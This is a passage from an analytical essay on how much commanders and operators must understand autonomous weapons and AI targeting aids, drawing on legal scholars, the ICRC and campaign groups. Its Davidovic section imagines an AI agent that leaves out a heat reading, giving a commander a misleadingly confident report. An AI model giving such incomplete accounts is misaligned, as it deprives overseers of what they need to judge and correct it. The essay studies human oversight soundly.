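It is less clear how much control Wood's limits guarantee. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is just using it criminally. Elsewhere in the article, Wood makes competence a condition of control, so users must know a machine well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. These positions are hard to reconcile. If competence is required, control depends on what the user knows. Otherwise, control may help establish who is to blame for an attack, but not whether the attack was lawful. Wood also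 excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

### What the operator would have to know

Wood gives no checklist, but the argument implies that an operator should know at least four things:

- How often the system makes mistakes in conditions like the present ones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) ties the danger to civilians to a weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances of use. For a decision-support system, the most useful figure is the share of its recommendations that turn out to be wrong in cases like the one on the screen.
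- Where it is known to fail. For the anti-tank weapon, this includes bulldozers and also soft ground, where a moving tank may cause too little vibration for the sensor to detect.
- How an enemy may deceive or disrupt it. The ICRC mentions hacking, spoofing (feeding the system false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's.
- How to stop it, how long any radio link will last, and what the weapon does if the link fails. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, which Wood quotes, calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

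Jonathan Kwik, who counts prediction as one of five parts of human control, would require some of the same knowledge. A sergeant could learn everything on the list without knowing what a neural network is, but only after testers had made the measurements.

### Good averages and unfamiliar conditions

High average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers try a classifier on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, 990 taken in summer and 10 in snow. It labels every summer picture correctly but gets half the snow pictures wrong. Its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but that figure would mislead an operator about to use it in snow.

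Testers can report each condition separately, but then they have fewer trials for each. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. After four trials without a mistake, they can say only that it is below about 53%. An operator may face a combination of conditions, such as snow at dusk beside a farm, that testers have tried no more than four times, if at all. The calculation also assumes that the battlefield resembles the trials, and the enemy will try to make it different. For reasons of this kind, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It is especially doubtful about complex swarms, whose members can interact in ways that nobody planned. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander who has only a probability distribution could reasonably anticipate such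 a swarm's effects.

That last point goes too far if it applies to probabilities in general. A gunner also knows only the probabilities of where the next shell will land, and artillery is still lawful. Wood compares the user of an autonomous weapon to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows an unseen civilian may be inside, but that risk doesn't mean the soldier has lost control of the grenade. Wood (2025) adds in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics who think autonomous weapons cannot distinguish lawful targets misunderstand the legal principle and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy these weapons.

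Still, gunners know that wind, temperature and barrel wear affect a shell and can correct for them, whereas a classifier may fail suddenly because of a difference that nobody thought to record. Wood's limits on area and time are a sensible way to restrict a classifier to conditions that testers have covered, but the operator still has to recognise when conditions have changed in a way that matters. If a classifier treats white sheets as a sign of a military truck, the operator won't learn this from a test record that lists the weather but not the colour of tarpaulins. Somebody therefore needs some explanatory understanding. Wood would mostly leave this to the designers, but accepts that knowing why a system makes certain choices might help soldiers learn its faults faster.

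### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

The duty to verify targets under Article 57 creates a separate problem that better test results would not solve. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating a weapon that will choose its own target, because the duty concerns the particular person or object the weapon will strike. An operator may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari cites the appeal judgment in the case of Dragomir Milošević, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to accept that the character of a whole zone could settle whether attacks in it were lawful.

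Sari divides verification into four elements. Attackers have to gather information about the possible target and its surroundings, and assess how reliable that information is. They also have to decide whether the target is legally a military objective, which Sari calls legal characterization. Finally, they have to confirm that what they are about to hit is what they checked, which Sari calls individuation. In a planned NATO strike, staff assemble a folder on the target, check the quality of the intelligence and validate the target with legal advice, sometimes weeks ahead. Individuation comes last, when the people carrying out the strike identify the target just before they attack.

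A Harpy crew completes the legal characterization before launch, when it chooses the signals for the library and decides how closely a detected signal must match them. The Harpy performs the other three elements wholly or partly itself, and it breaks off its attack if the radar it has chosen stops transmitting before impact. However well the crew knew the Harpy, it could not have done the individuation before launch, because there was no particular radar to confirm yet.

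Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that can recognise targets from camera images. In standard use, a person assigns each munition its target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds, and tracks the one it selects until it strikes. This weapon does more of the verification than the Harpy, and it relies on less direct evidence. The Harpy detects the hostile radar signal that defines its targets, while an image classifier uses learned features that only tend to accompany military vehicles. An operator who relies on the classifier needs to know how often those features cause it to misidentify targets.

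The ICRC, by contrast, treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Commanders must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and duration, much like those Wood recommends. Sari thinks this position is unstable. If only people may make the legal assessments, and they cannot finish them until there is a specific target, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

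Sari avoids that conclusion by arguing that Article 57 does not require people to perform every element themselves. A weapon that holds its fire when confidence in a match falls below a set level can give effect to the rule on doubt. Sari thinks proportionality is harder, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before the weapon has selected a target. The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person to make the judgement, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgement itself, but almost everyone agrees that present AI is not good enough. Or engineers could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful and still might not protect every civilian building.

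Defenders of predictive understanding can accept most of this. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military and required only what is feasible. A commander who sends a weapon into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships leaves very little chance of hitting the wrong target, even without choosing a particular ship. Sari adds that, other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. The commander would still need to know more than what the weapon tends to hit, including how it checks a target, how certain the identification must be and what the weapon does when the identification is uncertain.

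With a decision-support system, the operator has a specific target to examine before anyone attacks, so people can complete all four elements. They are still obliged to do so where feasible even if the system's error rate is low, because the operator cannot tell from that rate whether a given target is one of the errors.

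## The view that understanding can be shared across the chain of command

Wood would leave most explanatory understanding to a weapon's designers. Other writers go further and divide the necessary knowledge among designers, testers, lawyers, commanders and operators. On this view, nobody has to understand the whole system if each person understands their own part and passes on what the next person needs. US policy seems to assume something similar. In a passage quoted in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the Department of Defense promises that "relevant personnel" will have "an appropriate understanding" of AI, but does not explain how they will get it.

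Armed forces already divide knowledge in this way. Umbrello's *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021) retells Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot gets a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended mix of weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. Legal and military experts have already vetted the target, which the pilot never sees. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, which steer themselves by GPS. Umbrello thinks that the pilot knows too little to have meaningful control, and that people should look for control in the military organisation as a whole.

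Another argument for sharing understanding is that the operator may have too little time to think. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* describes a hypothetical Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks permission to strike and, with the operator still deciding, fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. An explanation would not have been much use to an operator with fifteen seconds to read it, but the people who let the drone fire without an answer, and the planner who sent it there, had far longer to think. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) also argues that targeting errors are likely to come from a series of linked human and machine errors, in which case improving the operator's knowledge would still leave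 many mistakes.

### Umbrello's two levels of control

Umbrello combines two accounts of control that others had developed separately. At the operational level, planners restrict what a weapon can do by choosing its mission, as they do with the pilot. At the design level, engineers make the weapon's behaviour respond to the reasons of the people who plan and use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* is the source of this second account, and it also requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand what it can do.

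Umbrello wants the people who plan operations to join design teams, because planners who know nothing about the design may choose a weapon that behaves badly where they send it, and designers who know nothing about operations may build one that cannot follow the limits planners need. A kill switch is not enough, because the commander using it may not understand what the weapon is doing or why.

The comparison with the pilot is weaker when an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, because nobody earlier in the chain can have checked that target. This is Sari's point about verification. In Ekelhof's example, by contrast, everyone was working on one compound, which people had identified before take-off. Umbrello accepts that planning may not provide enough control over ground weapons in changing situations, and hopes better design can make up for this. But an aircraft that searches for vehicles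 has the same problem. Dividing knowledge across the chain works best when people have chosen a specific target in advance.

### Designers, commanders and operators

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, gives the most detailed account of who decides what. Trabucco's three articles in *Volume 106 (2025)* of International Law Studies cover designers, commanders and operators in turn. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco's summary in Just Security, describes human control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life.

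Designers choose the learning method, the training data and how the interface presents information. In doing so, they can decide legal questions before any lawyer sees the weapon. For example, a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets. Trabucco wants lawyers involved from the start.

Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and where, for how long and against what. They also oversee training, updates and, if the weapon changes substantially, a further legal review. They need to know how the weapon may fail in particular conditions, but they do not need to write code. Trabucco thinks the limits commanders set can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

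Operators have three functions of their own:

- They guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it in line with the law and the commander's intent.
- They observe what it does in real time.
- They terminate an engagement if it risks breaking the law or going outside the mission's limits.

Trabucco regards operators as the last safeguard but thinks they have, in some ways, the least control. The weapon may act too fast for them to follow, or do nothing for so long that their attention drifts. The interface can also influence their judgment. In the Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not. Trabucco therefore wants designers and commanders to deal with these problems before the operator takes over.

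Even these limited functions require a good deal of knowledge. An operator cannot usefully observe a weapon without knowing how it normally behaves, or terminate an attack in time without knowing how long the weapon takes to respond. Some operators, such as a Harpy crew after launch, cannot perform these functions at all.

Users of decision-support systems have a larger role because they accept or reject particular targets. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that these systems also need legal safeguards throughout their life. But users still have a duty to check the targets, even when designers have done their work well.

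### What human involvement is for

Whether an army can share out the knowledge depends partly on why it wants people involved. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that policies on AI weapons need a taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, the taxonomy would separate the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. "Targets" here means the things a policy governs, such as one classifier or the whole process that leads to a strike. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) explains that the types include direct control, deliberation and the preservation of a commander's intent.

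Who needs to know what depends most on the purpose of human control. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) lists five purposes. Human control might make attacks safer and more precise, ensure that someone is responsible and can be held to account, protect human dignity and other moral values, give citizens a say and a chance to consent, or keep institutions stable. If the purpose is safety, an army should put people wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes, and some users may need to know only when not to trust the system. If it is responsibility, whoever will answer for the result needs enough explanation to form a justified belief. If it is dignity, most accounts require a person to be, in a meaningful sense, the last link in the chain.

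Sharing knowledge therefore suits safety very well, since it doesn't matter who catches a mistake. It suits responsibility only if the army makes clear who answers for what. It does little for dignity, because a tester's knowledge does not put a person at the end of the chain. As for institutional stability, Davidovic notes that sometimes the only benefit of human control is that it looks reassuring, and a person who sits at a console for that reason doesn't need to understand the weapon.

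### Who has to know what

In testing, knowledge and authority are already separate. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers characterise a system's properties, and the authority that fields it decides what is acceptable. Knowledge can also vary with rank. Wood and Rebera suggest that a senior commander might approve an opaque system from a general idea of what it can do, while a unit must consider which of its members know the system best. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* says commanders and operators should draw on the system's function, their training on it and their knowledge of the target when making the final decision.

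A workable division might look like this:

| Role | What the person must know | How it reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The training data, the intended use and the likely causes of failure | Interface, warnings and built-in limits |
| Tester | Error rates in each condition, and which conditions remain untested | Training exercises and performance tables |
| Reviewing lawyer | Which uses would be unlawful, given the test results | Conditions in the manual and rules of engagement |
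| Commander | The mission, the area, the civilians in it and the risk of failure there | Orders on targets, area, duration and when to abort |
| Operator | Normal behaviour, signs of trouble and how to stop the system | Practice with the system and live data |

Operators may never meet the designers, so they have to learn much of what the designers know through the interface. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes a test of Sidekick, software for autonomous combat aircraft, in which a person on the ground gave high-level commands and could intervene in real time. Sidekick's interface presents recommendations and combined data from several sensors. Combined data is easier to read, but if two sensors disagree about an object, the operator will know only if the designers chose to show the disagreement.

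### How knowledge gets lost

Each person in the chain shortens what they receive, and may cut the part that matters. Suppose the fault in the earlier classifier, which labels any vehicle under a white sheet as military, turned up in winter trials, and the test summary mentions only "reduced accuracy in snow". The reviewing lawyer approves the weapon on condition that nobody uses it in snow, and the commander repeats the condition in the order. In July, an operator who is following the order exactly launches the weapon over farmland where lorries stand under white plastic sheeting, and it attacks them.

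Even careful people lose a lot of information over several handovers. If a warning has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four steps from designer to operator, it reaches the operator only about 66% of the time. If the interface also shows the warning, with an independent 90% chance of the operator noticing it, the operator misses it only about 3% of the time. Neither route helps if developers never looked hard enough to find the fault, as with the Patriot missiles in Iraq.

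Handovers are harder between allies. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a target that a coalition partner's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have worked on the target for sixteen hours. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise, and the commander has to ask whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's.

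The article proposes a spoken check in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. A separate flag would mark suspect training data or a recently updated model, without stopping the strike. These steps should prevent people from forgetting to pass on information, but a commander can repeat "0.94" without knowing whether the model's training data included any case like this one. The legal officer's proposed script is more useful, because its first question is whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI. A good answer makes up for some of what the commander does not know about the model.

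### When everyone can blame someone else

Dividing the knowledge can also leave nobody responsible for the result. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how designers could say they built only an early framework, data scientists that they chose the best metrics, and quality staff that the system met every requirement. Managers could say they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself, and each excuse may be true. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, lists "diffusion of responsibility" as a risk of systems that select and act within defined missions.

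Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that operators blame themselves disproportionately for failures but share credit for successes with the whole team. In the white-sheet case, the operator would probably feel worst about the lorries, even though they had the least chance to learn of the fault.

Davidovic raises a deeper problem in the 2026 paper. People's judgement has to be close enough to an outcome to be part of an ordinary explanation of why it happened. A Harpy passes this test, since the crew's choice of which type of signal to load explains why it dived at a particular radar. Davidovic doubts that some agents built on large language models can pass it. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector might set its own intermediate goals, reorder them when a new radar track appears, and change its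 assessment because of a stored record of an earlier ambush. Even if everyone who built and deployed the agent did their part well, their intentions might not explain why it recommended one target rather than another.

### A responsible commander and written limits

Supporters of shared understanding can reply that armies connect what different people understand by putting one commander in charge and writing down what the weapon may do. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, offers the legal doctrine of that name as a model for defining meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace the word "control" with "command", because commanders already delegate to subordinates who act with some autonomy. Wood and Rebera hold that armies can redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. A commander who sends a platoon into a village is responsible for the decision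 even without knowing everything each soldier knows.

But a weapon is not a subordinate in the legal sense. Jenks and Roff (2022) explain in *AI Enabled Weapons* that command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' foreseeable violations, and argue that the theory will have to change for AI-enabled systems. If a classifier causes an unlawful killing and no person committed a crime, it is unclear what crime the commander failed to prevent. A commander may still be directly liable for ordering an unlawful attack if a prosecutor can prove knowledge or intent.

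The reply also assumes that the knowledge reaches the commander. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was breaking the law. If the same standard applied to weapons, every warning that failed to reach the commander would weaken the case against them. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter because it covers military commanders who should have known, but a court would still have to decide how much a commander should know about a classifier.

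Commanders must also be willing and able to refuse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) sees the most pressing ethical risk as commanders using AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. A commander with ninety seconds to decide and a score of 0.94 will be tempted to do so. Written limits help because people can draft them without that pressure, but they work only if they describe the actual danger in terms that someone can check on the day. The limit "do not use in snow" did not protect the lorries, but "do not use near vehicles under white sheets" would have.

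An army could strengthen the arrangement by holding the commander responsible for obtaining the testers' findings, including any warnings. It would also have to let the commander question the testers directly and delay the weapon's use until they answered.

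## The view that some systems cannot be understood well enough to use

Questioning the testers helps a commander only if the testers know the answers. Some writers think that nobody knows the answers for certain systems, and that no training, interface or test could supply them. They conclude that armed forces should not use those systems in targeting, and many of them want a treaty to prohibit those that are autonomous weapons.

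The most detailed recent argument is in Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Davidovic argues that the features that make agents built on large language models useful also defeat human judgement. Such agents would usually count as decision support.

### From data to decision

A language model on its own turns a prompt into text. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model plans steps toward a goal, other software carries them out by searching a database or redirecting a drone, for example, and the model processes the results and continues until it assesses the goal as met. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents for data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. The US company Anduril sells Lattice, a system that does this with thousands of sensors. Davidovic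 knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, and is unsure how far any army has got with such agents. But the US Department of Defense promised in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Older software could search only for things that programmers had anticipated, such as an object crossing a perimeter. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says in plain words that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. With details from elsewhere in the paper, the agent's work might go like this:

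1. The agent chooses which sensors to use. If one camera's picture is poor, it sends another drone without asking anyone. Davidovic calls this initiative.
2. Radar puts a truck's speed at 45 mph and a camera puts it at 38 mph. The agent treats these as two readings of the same truck, taken from different angles and with different delays. This is interpretation.
3. It splits the request into smaller goals, such as keeping every truck in view, and reorders them if a truck turns off the road. This is goal-directedness.
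4. Its records show that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle. It may therefore accept a less certain identification this time, or call in another sensor. This is dynamic memory.
5. It reports that three cameras picked up a little blue on one truck, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and gives a probability.
6. The commander decides what to do.

Suppose a hostage is equally likely to be in any of four trucks, and the commander wants to strike the three that aren't carrying the hostage. Cameras saw the blue on the second truck. If the blue is sixty times as likely to appear on the hostage's truck as on any other, the chance that the hostage is in the second truck rises to about 95%. But a heat sensor has also detected someone lying down in the fourth truck, and that evidence is just as strong. Together, the two readings give the second and fourth trucks a chance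 of about 49% each. If the agent has discarded the heat reading as noise, the commander sees a 95% chance supported by a true reason, and orders a strike that is about as likely as not to kill the hostage.

This is a problem for the idea that operators need only evidence they can check. The commander could check everything on the screen and find it correct, but would have no reason to look for a reading the agent had left out.

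Davidovic describes the result as a transfer of "normative and epistemic authority" to the machine. The agent makes morally important choices and determines what people believe when they make their own. It also decides when to consult a person. Programmers can write rules for that, but a language model may then interpret them. Memory makes mistakes harder to spot. If the agent treats two situations differently when they look identical to an observer, the observer cannot easily tell whether it had relevant information from an earlier mission or made a mistake.

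### Could people elsewhere in the process make up for it?

One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide every step, but doubts that their intentions would still explain the outcome in cases like that of the agent guarding a sector of airspace. Davidovic does not say how far removed from the outcome their judgement can be, but calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

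Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that it processes too much, too quickly, and that only another AI system could keep up. People would then be judging whether the supervising system worked properly, which is a different job from judging a target. This reply is convincing for supervision during an attack. Davidovic is also doubtful about checks made afterwards, but analysts could take a random sample of cases, spend a day on each, and look through everything the agent discarded. That would be too late to help the hostage, but it would show how often the agent leaves out something important.

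The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor working from a police officer's report. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person ends up in court mainly because of the officer's choice of evidence.

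The comparison explains why the final signature matters less than it seems to. It may not count against machines in particular, since human intelligence staff also discard most of what they collect. Unlike a machine, though, the police officer can be asked about the missing video and punished for hiding it. Davidovic's argument is therefore stronger on responsibility than on accuracy. An AI agent might leave out less than a tired analyst does, and Davidovic reports no experiment that compares them.

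Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations under present or foreseeable conditions. But Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic because armies are already adopting the agents, so the paper recommends new kinds of testing and some fixed rules that no language model interprets. It also advises governments to stop relying on human judgement as a safeguard where it cannot work, because a person who merely signs off is "window-dressing" and distracts from measures that might help.

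### How the work changes the operator

Davidovic's commander reasons normally from incomplete evidence, but the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that working with such systems also changes how people reason. She thinks a weapon stops being a tool that serves whatever purpose its user has when software selects what people see, sets the pace and offers them a short list of actions. Most debate still treats weapons as that kind of tool.

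One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could by hand. The Army stressed that ATLAS only presents a list of "objects of interest" and that a person chooses from it. But a list encourages the crew to consider which object to shoot first, and they might spend less time on whether to shoot at all than if they had to find the targets themselves.

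Schwarz draws on a briefing by Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the quick, automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. Fast computer systems encourage automatic reasoning, in which people play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. People also tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with intentions of its own. In the hostage case, both habits would make the commander less likely to wonder what the agent had left out.

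An operator who gets a questionable order from a human commander usually knows something about that commander's training and prejudices. If the order would put people with darker skin at greater risk, the operator may recognise the bias and object. Schwarz doubts that the operator could recognise the same bias in software without knowing what data it learned from.

Giving operators better information would not fully answer Schwarz's objection. Schwarz borrows an account of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires people to know enough to foresee what may happen and to decide through a process that is their own. An operator who knows every error rate could still be relying on the machine's interpretation of the situation. Schwarz fears that people who work like this for long enough will lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing.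 The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* attributes a similar worry, "moral deskilling", to the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome some of these problems, but thinks frequent software updates prevent operators from learning how a system behaves. An army could freeze the software for the length of a deployment, but it could not then fix any faults it discovered until the deployment ended. Operators would also still be under pressure to approve targets quickly if the enemy had faster systems.

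Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) makes a related argument against relying on human approval in decision-support systems. If the system's target profile does not give operators the information they need to judge whether an attack is lawful, their approval becomes a "nominal input" that may make the attack look legitimate without adding any legal or moral judgement.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners would prohibit

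The leading treaty proposals cover less than these arguments do. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would each prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but neither proposal covers decision-support systems. Under either one, an army could still use Davidovic's agent to find targets for a person to approve. The rules might apply if the agent could launch the strikes itself.

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC bases this recommendation on the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. It argues that users cannot direct a weapon at a specific military objective if the weapon is too opaque for them to understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using one to "blind firing". Such a weapon would be indiscriminate by nature, however careful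 its user. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation.

The wording leaves unclear whether failing one of the three conditions is enough for a weapon to be banned. The 2021 recommendation joins the conditions with "and", so a weapon that failed any one of them would apparently be banned. The later passage on blind firing uses "or", and could refer only to a user who can do none of the three. If a weapon used an image classifier whose error rate testers have measured well but whose choices nobody can explain, the first reading would prohibit it and the second might not. The comparison with blind firing is also too strong for that weapon, because someone firing blindly has no way to favour tanks over buses. The comparison fits better when test results reveal little about how the weapon will behave where it is used.

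Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asks that users have "a sufficient functional understanding" of how a system works. They would also have to know how it will behave where they send it, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to explain its effects after an attack. The campaign would ban any autonomous weapon for which users cannot meet these requirements. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives examples, including weapons whose area or duration of use nobody can limit, and weapons that could change their type of target during an operation without human approval. The campaign might well allow Wood's anti-tank weapon, which has a fixed area and time limit.

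Both organisations would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign's main reason is that these weapons reduce people to objects, which it considers wrong even if someone has meaningful control over the weapons. This objection does not depend on how well anyone understands them. The ICRC adds a practical reason, that people move and behave in too many ways for a general target profile to distinguish a fighter from someone who is surrendering. An army could fence off an area to keep civilians out, but Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that this would not fully solve the problem, and a fence would not protect wounded soldiers inside it.

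The ICRC wants these rules adopted before the weapons become common. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had widely used the lasers.

### The case against prohibition

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that opponents of these weapons imagine human soldiers who see clearly and reason calmly, when real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened or angry. He defends the claim that autonomous weapons could come to obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Heller was replying to critics including Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, and he quotes the objection that soldiers should be compared with autonomous violence as it actually happens, not with a perfectly rational machine.

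A lower error rate would not settle whether a machine protects civilians, because that also depends on how many more attacks the army chooses to make. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks, and a machine does so in 2. Over 500 attacks, the machine would make 10 such mistakes and the crews 20. But if the machine's speed led the army to carry out 1,500 attacks, it would make 30.

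Opponents of a ban also point out that armed forces already rely on missile defences that act alone. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants AI regulated, thinks the best military argument for autonomy is that jamming makes a weapon useless if it needs a radio link. But ARI accepts that jamming also prevents a person from stopping a mistake.

The disagreement about defence is smaller than it looks. The ICRC acknowledges that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and under supervision, and its proposal would allow such uses to continue within limits. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality, but neither the ICRC nor the campaign seeks a ban on every autonomous weapon.

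ARI wants the US Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, instead of imposing a ban. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that have to react faster. Suppliers would also have to document known failures before they won a contract. Five seconds might be long enough to notice a school bus on a screen, but it is far too short to ask which readings an agent discarded. The rule therefore does little to address Davidovic's or Schwarz's concerns, though the documented failures could help the people who plan the mission.

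People may understand some limited uses well enough. Davidovic accepts that some agents are compatible with human control, and that human checks can reduce mistakes by software that recognises objects for one-way attack drones. An army could also let an agent direct the sensors but have it pass on everything they record, so that people could combine the evidence themselves. The army would then lose much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

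### Disagreements of fact and of principle

Heller complains that critics sometimes refuse to compare machines with soldiers, and at other times seem to predict that machines will never obey the law as well as soldiers do. The prediction is a factual claim that evidence could disprove, as are the claims that test results will not carry over to new battlefields and that experienced operators will stop questioning the software. Testers could examine Davidovic's worry about missing evidence by planting signs of a hostage in a rehearsal and counting how often the agent reported them. If it reported them 999 times in 1,000 under varied and realistic conditions, the safety argument against it would be much weaker.

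No such result would answer the campaign's objection to machines that target people. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either, and that respecting people might mean choosing whichever weapon kills fewer civilians. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let a machine select a person to kill can accept every casualty figure and still disagree. Schwarz's demand that the decision be the operator's own is also a matter of principle, although experiments could help show how much software shapes that decision.

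Davidovic's position depends on both factual questions and value judgements. Researchers can investigate whether a commander's intentions explain what an agent did, but they cannot establish by experiment how much that should matter if the agent makes fewer mistakes than people. Armed forces and their suppliers are almost the only ones able to test the factual questions realistically, so it seems reasonable to expect them to keep these agents out of lethal targeting until they have run those tests.

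## What would count as adequate understanding

Testing the people who use a weapon requires a standard for passing, but the official texts mostly use general terms without setting one. An earlier UN draft called for the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for that line to be restored after it was deleted. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) criticised the draft for not requiring users to "adequately understand" a system and its potential effects where they use it. Neither explains what level would be adequate.

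Several scholars have proposed conditions that a person's knowledge must meet. Their proposals are easier to compare when applied to an invented weapon, a loitering munition that hunts for armoured vehicles. It circles for up to forty minutes over a square of farmland, four kilometres on each side. A trained classifier scores every vehicle the camera picks up, and the munition dives at the first one that scores above 0.9. The operator watches the video and can call off the dive while the radio link holds. Nobody has tested the munition in fog, but in daylight trials over open country it attacked 90% of the armoured vehicles it flew over, 2% of the lorries and 30% of the tracked excavators.

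### Who must understand, and enough for what

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy and asked what their users know. They arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
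3. Design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon.

The first condition rules out someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The second sets how much the operator must know. Horowitz and Scharre preferred it to a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, which demanded "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". People who fired catapults did not have that awareness. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot is in control.

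An operator of the munition meets the second condition if they can explain why it is lawful to launch over this farmland this morning. They would need to know roughly what enemy vehicles are there, what else is there, and how often the munition confuses the two. Someone who knows the munition thoroughly but has not asked whether anyone is digging drains today would fail. The condition's weakness is that people who disagree about the law can also disagree about who meets it. Israel and the ICRC, for example, disagree about how far an attacker must foresee a weapon's effects, so they could reach different conclusions about the same operator.

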